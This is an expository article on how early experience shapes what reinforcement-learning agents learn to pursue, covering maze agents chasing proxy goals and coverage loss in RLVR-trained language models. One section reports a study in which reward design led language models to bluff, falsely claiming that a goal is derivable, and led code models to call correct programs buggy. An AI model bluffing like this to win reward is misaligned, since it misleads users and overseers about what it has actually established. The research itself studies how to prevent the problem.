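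Bjorck and colleagues also tested whether poor image features lead to poor behaviour, which then provides poor data for learning features. Starting with features from a successful agent barely reduced the variation in scores. Normalising the last hidden layer of both the actor and the critic reduced it much more. On the walking task, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 350 to 7, while the average rose from 769 to 962.

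Much of this variation therefore came from an unstable network, which a small change could fix. The same fix might not reduce differences in goals. Agents can earn identical rewards in training whether they find a yellow line by its redness or its greenness, so making their scores more similar would not give them the same preference.

The pairing method would also work for goals. Researchers could copy a maze agent at several points during training, continue training each copy with new random events, and compare the copies' final preferences. If copies made at the start developed unrelated preferences, but copies made after the first thousand rewards agreed, then early experience would have determined the preference. Making some copies explore more during that early period would test whether the agent's own behaviour contributed to the result.

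### Choosing levels that expose the proxy

Chance has less influence when training penalises the proxy. The level-selection methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested do this by favouring levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls far short of the best possible.

When only 1% of randomly drawn mazes have the goal outside the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01. If an adversary always picked the maze with the highest regret, the agent's regret would be 1 in every episode, making the incentive to change a hundred times as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the best possible against such an adversary must also be close to the best possible on any other mix of the same levels. This holds no matter how rare the levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy were originally.

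Their practical methods kept a store of 4,096 high-regret levels. Some training cycles only tested the agent on new levels to see whether any belonged in the store, and the others trained it on stored levels. One method, ACCEL, also altered copies of stored levels by moving walls or the agent's starting point.

In the corner maze, agents trained on random levels still went to the corner when 1% of levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods did not. When the share was 0.001%, only ACCEL still avoided the failure, using each level's true best score.

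The study trained agents for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 levels with 128 steps each, which implies about 1.6 million levels in total. If 1% of these were distinguishing levels, the agents trained on random levels would have met about 16,000 of them and still pursued the proxy. ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 from the original mix at 0.001%, but it could keep them, copy them and train on them repeatedly.

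Selecting the levels where the agent scores lowest does not work. In the corner maze, that rule filled about 80% of the store with unsolvable levels, usually because walls blocked the way to the goal. Unsolvable levels have zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing on them.

Regret-based selection adapts to the proxy the current agent has learned. If the agent in one run happens to favour the corner and the agent in another favours a different landmark, each should get more of the levels where its own preference fails. This should make the final goal depend less on luck, but the published results are mostly averages over seeds and do not show how much individual runs differed. Regret-based selection would not have helped with the red and green channels, because no training level separated them. When no existing level distinguished the goal from the proxy, ACCEL could overcome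 this only if the researchers allowed it to create levels that did, for instance by moving the goal out of the corner.

Another experiment changed how easily the network could detect the proxy. The intended goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy was a dish, which usually lay in the same square. The agent's input was a stack of grids representing the maze, in which one grid marked the cheese and one or more marked the dish. When a single grid marked the dish, even agents trained on random levels were fairly resistant to the proxy. Adding redundant dish grids made them much more likely to pursue the dish. The added grids carried no new information, so the change must have come from how easily the network learned to use the dish.

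### Early reinforcement or the simplest solution?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about path dependence, the idea that what an agent ends up valuing depends on the course of its training. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, mainly to explain human values. On their account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, especially in similar situations, rather than directly becoming what the learner wants. Repeated strengthening builds "shards", influences on behaviour that become active in particular contexts.

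Early rewards could then have lasting effects by shaping the computations that later learning builds on and by changing where the agent goes, as with the maze agent's corner habit. A sufficiently capable agent might even avoid experiences that it expected to change its values.

The opposing view is that training favours the same simple solution whatever its path. One mathematical version comes from singular learning theory, which studies how Bayesian learning trades accuracy against complexity. In a simplified form, the theory assigns each kind of solution a cost of

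nL + λ log n,

where n is the amount of data, L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The lowest cost wins, and the order in which the data arrived does not appear in the formula. If two solutions fit equally well and their λ values differ by 1, then after 10,000 examples the simpler one is favoured by about 10,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. If their λ values are equal, these terms do not favour either.

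*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret. The extended theory predicts that agents begin with simple, high-regret policies and move to complex, low-regret ones. In a grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while complexity rose. This supports a regular order of stages, but two agents could pass through similar stages and still differ over which of two equally simple cues to follow.

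CoinRun does not settle the dispute. Running right may be the simplest successful policy, but every agent also earned its early rewards by running right, so shard theory predicts the same result. The red and green lines are more informative. They count against the claim that training always reaches the same solution, but not against a preference for simplicity. The two channels are about equally simple to use, so something other than simplicity has to determine which one an agent learns to use.

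### Does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young's two-stage maze training tests path dependence more directly. In some runs, the first and second objects shared a colour or a shape. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, and later added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

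A simplified version of Brown and Young's model of this process assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, that all features are equally easy to learn, and that training continues until the target object has a value of 1. Each stage divides the remaining shortfall equally between the target's two features. Training first on a red diamond gives red and diamond values of 0.5 each. When training moves to a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each.

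| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Reversing the order reverses the preference between diamond and cross. In this simplified model, the agent prefers the object from the first stage (worth 1.25) to the one it trained on most recently (worth 1). If the two objects share no feature, each stage starts from zero and the order makes no difference. Brown and Young's agents also showed strong order effects only when the objects shared a feature.

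Across all the agents, though, the order of training mattered little, and much less than what an agent had trained on. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that treated both training stages as simultaneous and 77.3% for one that used only the last stage. The average may understate the effect of order where it occurs, because only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had objects that shared exactly one feature.

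The lasting preference for the first object is evidence of path dependence only to the extent that the results differ when the order is reversed. A learner that ignored order would also value both objects, because it had received rewards for both. The researchers also chose the order deliberately and trained each agent with a single seed, so the experiment shows what effect a large early difference can have, but not whether chance produces differences that large.

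The second stage also put little training pressure against these agents' first preference. In the mazes without distractors, the old object was absent, so a preference for it did not reduce reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a cheese-and-dish maze in which pursuing the proxy, the dish, did reduce reward. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained on random levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. Longer training helped much less when the share of distinguishing levels was lower.

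It is also hard to say in advance which solution is simpler. Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. Both used image-processing networks and PPO, but their mazes differed in object size, background and colours. Unless researchers measure how easily a particular network learns each cue, they can use simplicity to explain either result afterwards.

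The evidence so far supports shard theory's claim that earlier rewards can affect what an agent learns to value later. Its claim that early values steer an agent away from corrective experience has not been comparably tested. Brown and Young's agents had a single rewarded object in each training maze, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's had no corrective experience to avoid. A proper test would need mazes with an optional second line, where an agent that happened to find its first rewards in the corner could stop looking elsewhere.

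## Are early preferences amplified when language models are trained by reinforcement?

A language model begins reinforcement learning with far more habits than a newly initialised maze agent, because pretraining on a large amount of text has already taught it how to set out a calculation, when to write code and how to phrase an answer. Pretraining is therefore the early experience most likely to matter here.

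In RLVR, the problems come from a fixed set, but the current policy generates the answers that the automatic checker grades, and the usual methods keep no replay buffer. If the model stops using a particular approach to answering, that approach disappears from its training data.

Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems (the numbers are invented):

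| | Easy, per attempt | Hard, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training nearly doubles pass@1 but cuts pass@256 by almost half. Researchers call this kind of fall shrinking coverage. A model may also fail because it rarely tries the approach that works, so the fall doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability.

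### One answer format takes over

Many studies of RLVR start from models whose pretraining data are secret, so nobody can tell where a behaviour came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text and worked solutions. The solutions came from three datasets with recognisable formats: TinyGSM uses Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 uses Python code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

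The researchers then trained the models on grade-school maths problems, mostly with PPO, and counted how often each format appeared during training. Within its first pass through the problems, a small model already trained on all three formats came to write almost only TinyGSM-style functions. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. By the end of training, the most common of 64 sampled answers was right about 5% more often than before, but pass@64 had fallen slightly.

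A larger model with the same three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on harder problems it had not practised, so training did more than pick a format.

One small model saw only TinyGSM solutions in pretraining, and at first it sometimes put single and sometimes double quotation marks around the description at the top of each function. During PPO, it came to use only one style. Python accepts both, so this looks like the tendency of softmax policy gradients to concentrate probability on one of several equally rewarded answers, although one style might also have been correlated with better solutions.

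### Which format wins?

Reinforcement learning sometimes made a format dominant even though the model had used another more often at the start. A small model that had trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format became dominant within the first pass through the problems.

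The equation for a policy with one logit per option makes this less surprising. If each format is an option and the remaining 10% of answers are always wrong, the rarer format starts to catch up at once when its accuracy is more than about 9% higher than the common format's, such as 22% against 20%. The update compares each answer with an average that comes mostly from the common format, so that format can't be far above the average. With exact gradients, the more accurate format should eventually win even if its advantage is smaller.

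That prediction failed when Zhao and colleagues doubled the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight. The starting mix of formats was similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It ended up less accurate than the four-pass model, and its accuracy fell near the end of training. The researchers call this a failure of the method but do not identify the cause. The extra pretraining may have let answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format improve faster once reinforcement learning began, an effect omitted from a theoretical model that assumes fixed accuracies.

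Model size also changed the winner:

| Parameters | Solutions in pretraining | Winning format | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | no | yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | yes | no |
| 1 billion | all three datasets | prose | no | no |

In the last row, prose was the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate, yet prose became the dominant format, and the model finished with higher accuracy than the small model trained on the same data. A larger network may have more room to improve at reasoning in prose. These models amplified a format they had learned in pretraining, but neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy was enough to predict which one.

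An early lead during RLVR did not always last either. In one GRPO run, prose seemed about to become dominant before the model switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped during the switch.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model preserved some variety. When the penalty's strength, β, was 0.01 rather than 0.001, the small model still favoured TinyGSM but kept some prose answers. Its final pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as setting β to 0.001.

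In theory, the best policy under the penalised objective keeps correct answers in their original proportions, as with the two equally good maze routes, so both formats should survive wherever both could solve a problem. The near-total takeover must therefore come from how training reaches a high reward, including what the network learns on one problem and applies to others.

### Solving fewer problems in many tries

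Learning to solve one problem can make a correct answer to another less likely. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen and colleagues measured this while training models on about 40,000 maths problems. They collected answers from each base model (the model before RLVR) and found that the correct ones became less probable as training went on. Pass@1 rose, but after about 300 steps pass@256 had dropped below the base model's. The models improved mostly on problems that the base model was already likely to answer correctly.

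GRPO cannot easily repair this damage on hard problems, because a group produces no update when all its answers are wrong. In a group of 16 answers, this happens 85% of the time at a success rate of 1%, and 98% of the time at a success rate of 0.1%. The eventual recovery seen in ray interference may therefore never happen here.

A strategy can also spread to problems where it works less well. Some of the models could reason either in code or in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, and the models used it more as training went on. They also moved to prose on Minerva, a set of test problems where code had been more accurate at the start. Their performance then fell on the Minerva problems they had solved with code.

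The researchers' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's single most likely answer is wrong. It also changes the penalty. The usual one mainly discourages answers that the base model would rarely give, whereas SELF penalises the model for dropping answers that the base model did give. These are the results on Minerva:

| Model | Measure | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
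| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@1 | 16.8% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| | Pass@256 | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | 11.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| | Pass@256 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 17.0% |
| | Pass@256 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 57.4% |

GRPO slightly raised pass@256 for the Llama model, so coverage did not shrink everywhere. SELF kept more coverage than GRPO in all three cases, but it combines two changes, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

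### Easy problems against hard ones

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* widened the term "primacy bias" to include pretraining. In its digit experiment, the pretrained classifier also lost coverage under GRPO, while the randomly initialised one did not. In the main version, Nguyen and colleagues made the i-th most common digit appear in pretraining in proportion to i^(−1.2), so the most common digit was about 16 times as frequent as the rarest.

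The paper tested GRPO on three sets of images: one with mostly common digits, one with mostly rare digits, and one with equal numbers of each. The pretrained network eventually lost coverage on all three. The paper attributes this mainly to a learning problem, in which features suited to the common digits change too little. But the randomly initialized network also had an advantage in exploration. An untrained classifier usually gives every digit a probability of roughly 10%, so it soon samples the correct label, whereas a pretrained one can be confidently wrong about a rare digit and hardly ever sample the correct label. Training both networks directly on the correct labels would separate the two explanations.

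The researchers then sorted 7,500 maths problems by difficulty and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, on different parts of the set. The table shows pass@128 on three sets of test problems after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
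| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, although it barely raised accuracy on those problems. With Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard problems again beat training on all problems, but coverage still fell below the base model's on two of the three tests. Each configuration had only one run, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

"Hard" here means that accuracy was still low after an initial round of RLVR, so the finding that these problems improve little follows partly from how they were chosen.

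Overall coverage can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. When the researchers extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model gradually forgot easier problems, and overall pass@128 fell. On problems that the base model had never solved in its samples, pass@128 kept rising. A fresh set of samples from the base model would also have solved a few of these by luck, but training on the full set of problems did not produce the same gains.

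### Choosing a strategy for each problem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof treats a model as a single mixture of strategies that it applies to every problem. If wⱼ is the probability of using strategy j, and qₓⱼ is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, the model solves x with probability

pₓ = w₁qₓ₁ + w₂qₓ₂ + … .

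The weights must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any change that improves pass@1 makes at least one problem harder to solve. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k. However, the model loses nothing by switching to a strategy that is at least as good as all the others on every problem.

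Liu concludes that reinforcement can only make a model better at some problems by making it worse at others. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the model uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem. A model that can recognise the type of problem could use each strategy where it works.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in a controlled experiment that reinforcement learning amplified a language model's early preferences. Their problems involve arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which are represented by unfamiliar symbols. In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it sees the result and has to recover the starting number. They first taught a small language model to solve problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. They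 then trained it with GRPO on longer problems. The table shows accuracy on these before and after GRPO.

| Methods taught | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

A model that used one fixed mixture of the two trained methods would average only about 55% across the two types of problem. The model that knew both methods did far better because it learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. It took about 40 updates to learn most of this. It improved at the chosen method more slowly, and only when the training problems were harder than its starting examples.

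This kind of selection can look like a habit being amplified. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, the share of the model's answers that used the forward method rose from half to about 90%. Accuracy was still close to perfect, because the model was choosing the method to suit the problem.

The experiment's conditions favoured selection. The model started by using each method half of the time, so more than 99% of groups of eight answers contained both methods. A useful method that appeared once in 10,000 answers would have been much harder to select. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw no new methods emerge, and the models that knew only one method never exceeded that method's limits.

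### Building a new strategy

New strategies did emerge in a different controlled setting. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. In one example, the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", so "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". A model that goes directly from "bae" to "a" has combined two rules into a valid shortcut that did not appear in pretraining.

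During GRPO, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On some problems, applying the rules one at a time would take too many tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. At first the model got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps.

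The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After GRPO, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. A likely reason is that 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model could earn rewards on those while it developed shortcuts that later helped on longer ones.

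GRPO also did better than repeatedly training the model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation copied every step of a successful answer, including invalid shortcuts that happened not to make the answer wrong. GRPO also learned from failed answers to the same problem, so it could discourage steps that appeared more often in failed answers.

Pretraining still limited what the model could learn. Shortcuts became common only if the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. A model that had seen a similar number of reductions, but fewer in succession, developed far fewer shortcuts.

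Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model that they trained with GRPO to simplify logic circuits. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve step by step. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts, although it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied one shortcut correctly in seven of nine test circuits, though no training example had demonstrated or required it.

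### Useful selection or lock-in?

Amplifying an early preference is useful when the preferred strategy earns more reward than the alternatives on the problems at hand. It becomes lock-in when an alternative would earn more, perhaps after some training, but the model now tries it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

By this standard, the small model's shift from 28% TinyGSM answers to nearly 100% was a useful selection. The model that converged on the less accurate format is a plausible case of lock-in. In a batch of 64 problems with eight answers each, a format that makes up 0.1% of answers has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once, while one that makes up 0.001% appears in about one batch in 200. To test for lock-in, researchers could start some of the second model's answers with the opening line of a TinyGSM function. If those answers received higher rewards and the model then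 returned to TinyGSM, the obstacle would have been a lack of TinyGSM answers to learn from.

The shift from code to prose on Minerva is harder to classify. It raised reward on the training problems, so more exploration on those problems would not necessarily have prevented it. The training set would have needed more problems where code was the better choice.

### When a model stops trying

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the clearest case of lock-in in a language model. Its main experiments use logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. If the goal does not follow, the model can say so and list everything that does, which earns a reward of r if a checker accepts the list. Or it can bluff by claiming that the goal follows, which earns b without a valid proof. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded bluffs on purpose to imitate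 code review, where tests can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct.

If the checker accepts a share p of the model's lists, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Attempts pay better when

pr/b > 1.

But p can rise with practice. One model started with p at 0.77, and the researchers set the rewards so that pr/b was 0.95. Bluffing therefore earned slightly more reward, and in four runs the share of honest verdicts fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 48%. The remaining honest attempts kept improving, though, which raised p to 0.86 or 0.87 and pr/b to about 1.06. The share of honest verdicts then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs.

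At a starting ratio of 0.80, honest attempts died out before they had improved enough, and the runs never recovered. When 3% of answers are honest attempts, only about a fifth of groups of eight contain one. Those attempts still earn less reward on average than bluffs, because p has not risen. A brief burst of exploration would therefore not be enough, since the model would need to keep practising honest attempts despite their lower reward until they improved enough to compete with bluffs.

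To confirm that practice made the difference, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving the lists no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs with pr/b below 1, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the checker runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between.

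Chance decided the outcome in a narrow range of ratios. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered and the other did not, although they had looked alike for the first 30 steps. The run that recovered had fallen further at first. According to the researchers' model, chance matters between about 0.92 and 0.95 for this base model. Outside that range, the rewards and the starting skill largely determine the outcome.

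Puzzles where the goal does follow also pushed the model towards bluffing, because learning to say "derivable" on them made it more likely to say the same on the others. Honesty therefore dipped early even in runs where pr/b was slightly above 1. In the one code-review run that removed the correct programs from training, the dip disappeared, but the model then called every correct program buggy. Rewarding the model too heavily for finding bugs had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

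The order of training mattered too. On harder puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to rewards at which the original model's ratio was 0.92. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. When the original model trained on the second set of rewards from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%.

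The collapsed models still had the information they needed to tell the puzzles apart. A simple classifier fitted to one base model's internal activations before reinforcement learning still ranked the two types of puzzle well in all ten of that model's collapsed versions. This is evidence against a general failure of the models' features, but it does not show that the models could still write valid lists.

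### Resetting the reference or the weights

Language-model training can reset either the reference policy, which the penalty compares the model against, or the model itself, and these two resets have nearly opposite effects.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reference resets in a long RLVR run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty for doing so could come to dominate the updates and stop further progress. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's running averages, but kept the model's own weights. In one case, a reset allowed the model to recover from a sharp drop in its score on programming problems and keep improving.

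The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model on maths and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles. The resets were only part of the reason, because the researchers also changed the training data, the rewards and the number of answers per problem between stages.

After a reference reset, the penalty preserves the model's newer preferences instead of its older ones. Suppose two equally good approaches start at 60:40 and drift to 89:11. The original penalty pulls the model back towards 60:40, but after a reset it pulls towards 89:11. Repeated resets also weaken the original reference's effect. If training reaches the best penalised policy before each reset, the factor exp(r/β) from the earlier formula becomes exp(mr/β) after m stages, which is the same as a single stage with a penalty m times weaker.

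Reference resets do not restore variety that the model has already lost. *Scaling Up RL* used other methods for that, including sampling at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common, and an update rule that lets the probabilities of unlikely words rise further. A high temperature alone only delayed the loss of variety.

Liu and colleagues, whose small language model failed to recover from heavy priming, instead reset the model's own weights. Their method, LoRR, applies to learning from pairs of better and worse answers rather than RLVR. It trains several times on each batch of problems, and before each update it moves the weights part of the way back to their values at the start of this training:

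θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_start,

where a smaller α means a stronger reset. Moving the weights towards random values, as resets in game-playing agents usually do, would erase pretraining.

LoRR improved several training methods on maths and general reasoning. Besides resetting weights, it mixes in the original example answers and trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair, so the improvement cannot be credited to the resets alone. Like a replay buffer, the example answers give the model something to relearn from after a reset.

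Moving the weights back can undo habits from the latest stage of training, but it strengthens the influence of pretraining, so it would help bring back an unwanted preference that pretraining caused. *Echo Chamber* tested a related method, expert iteration, in which the researchers repeatedly collected the model's correct answers and fine-tuned on them, starting from the original pretrained weights each time. The models shifted only mildly towards one format, but they were also less accurate than with PPO. Zhao and colleagues suspect that returning to the original weights preserved the variety. Removing duplicate answers may also have contributed, since it stops a common answer from counting many times.

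A reference reset would harm a model that has collapsed into bluffing, because the new reference would be a policy that almost never makes an honest attempt. Restoring the original weights should bring honest attempts back, but it would also discard any improvement in p. Under the same rewards, at a ratio of 0.80, the model would probably collapse into bluffing again.
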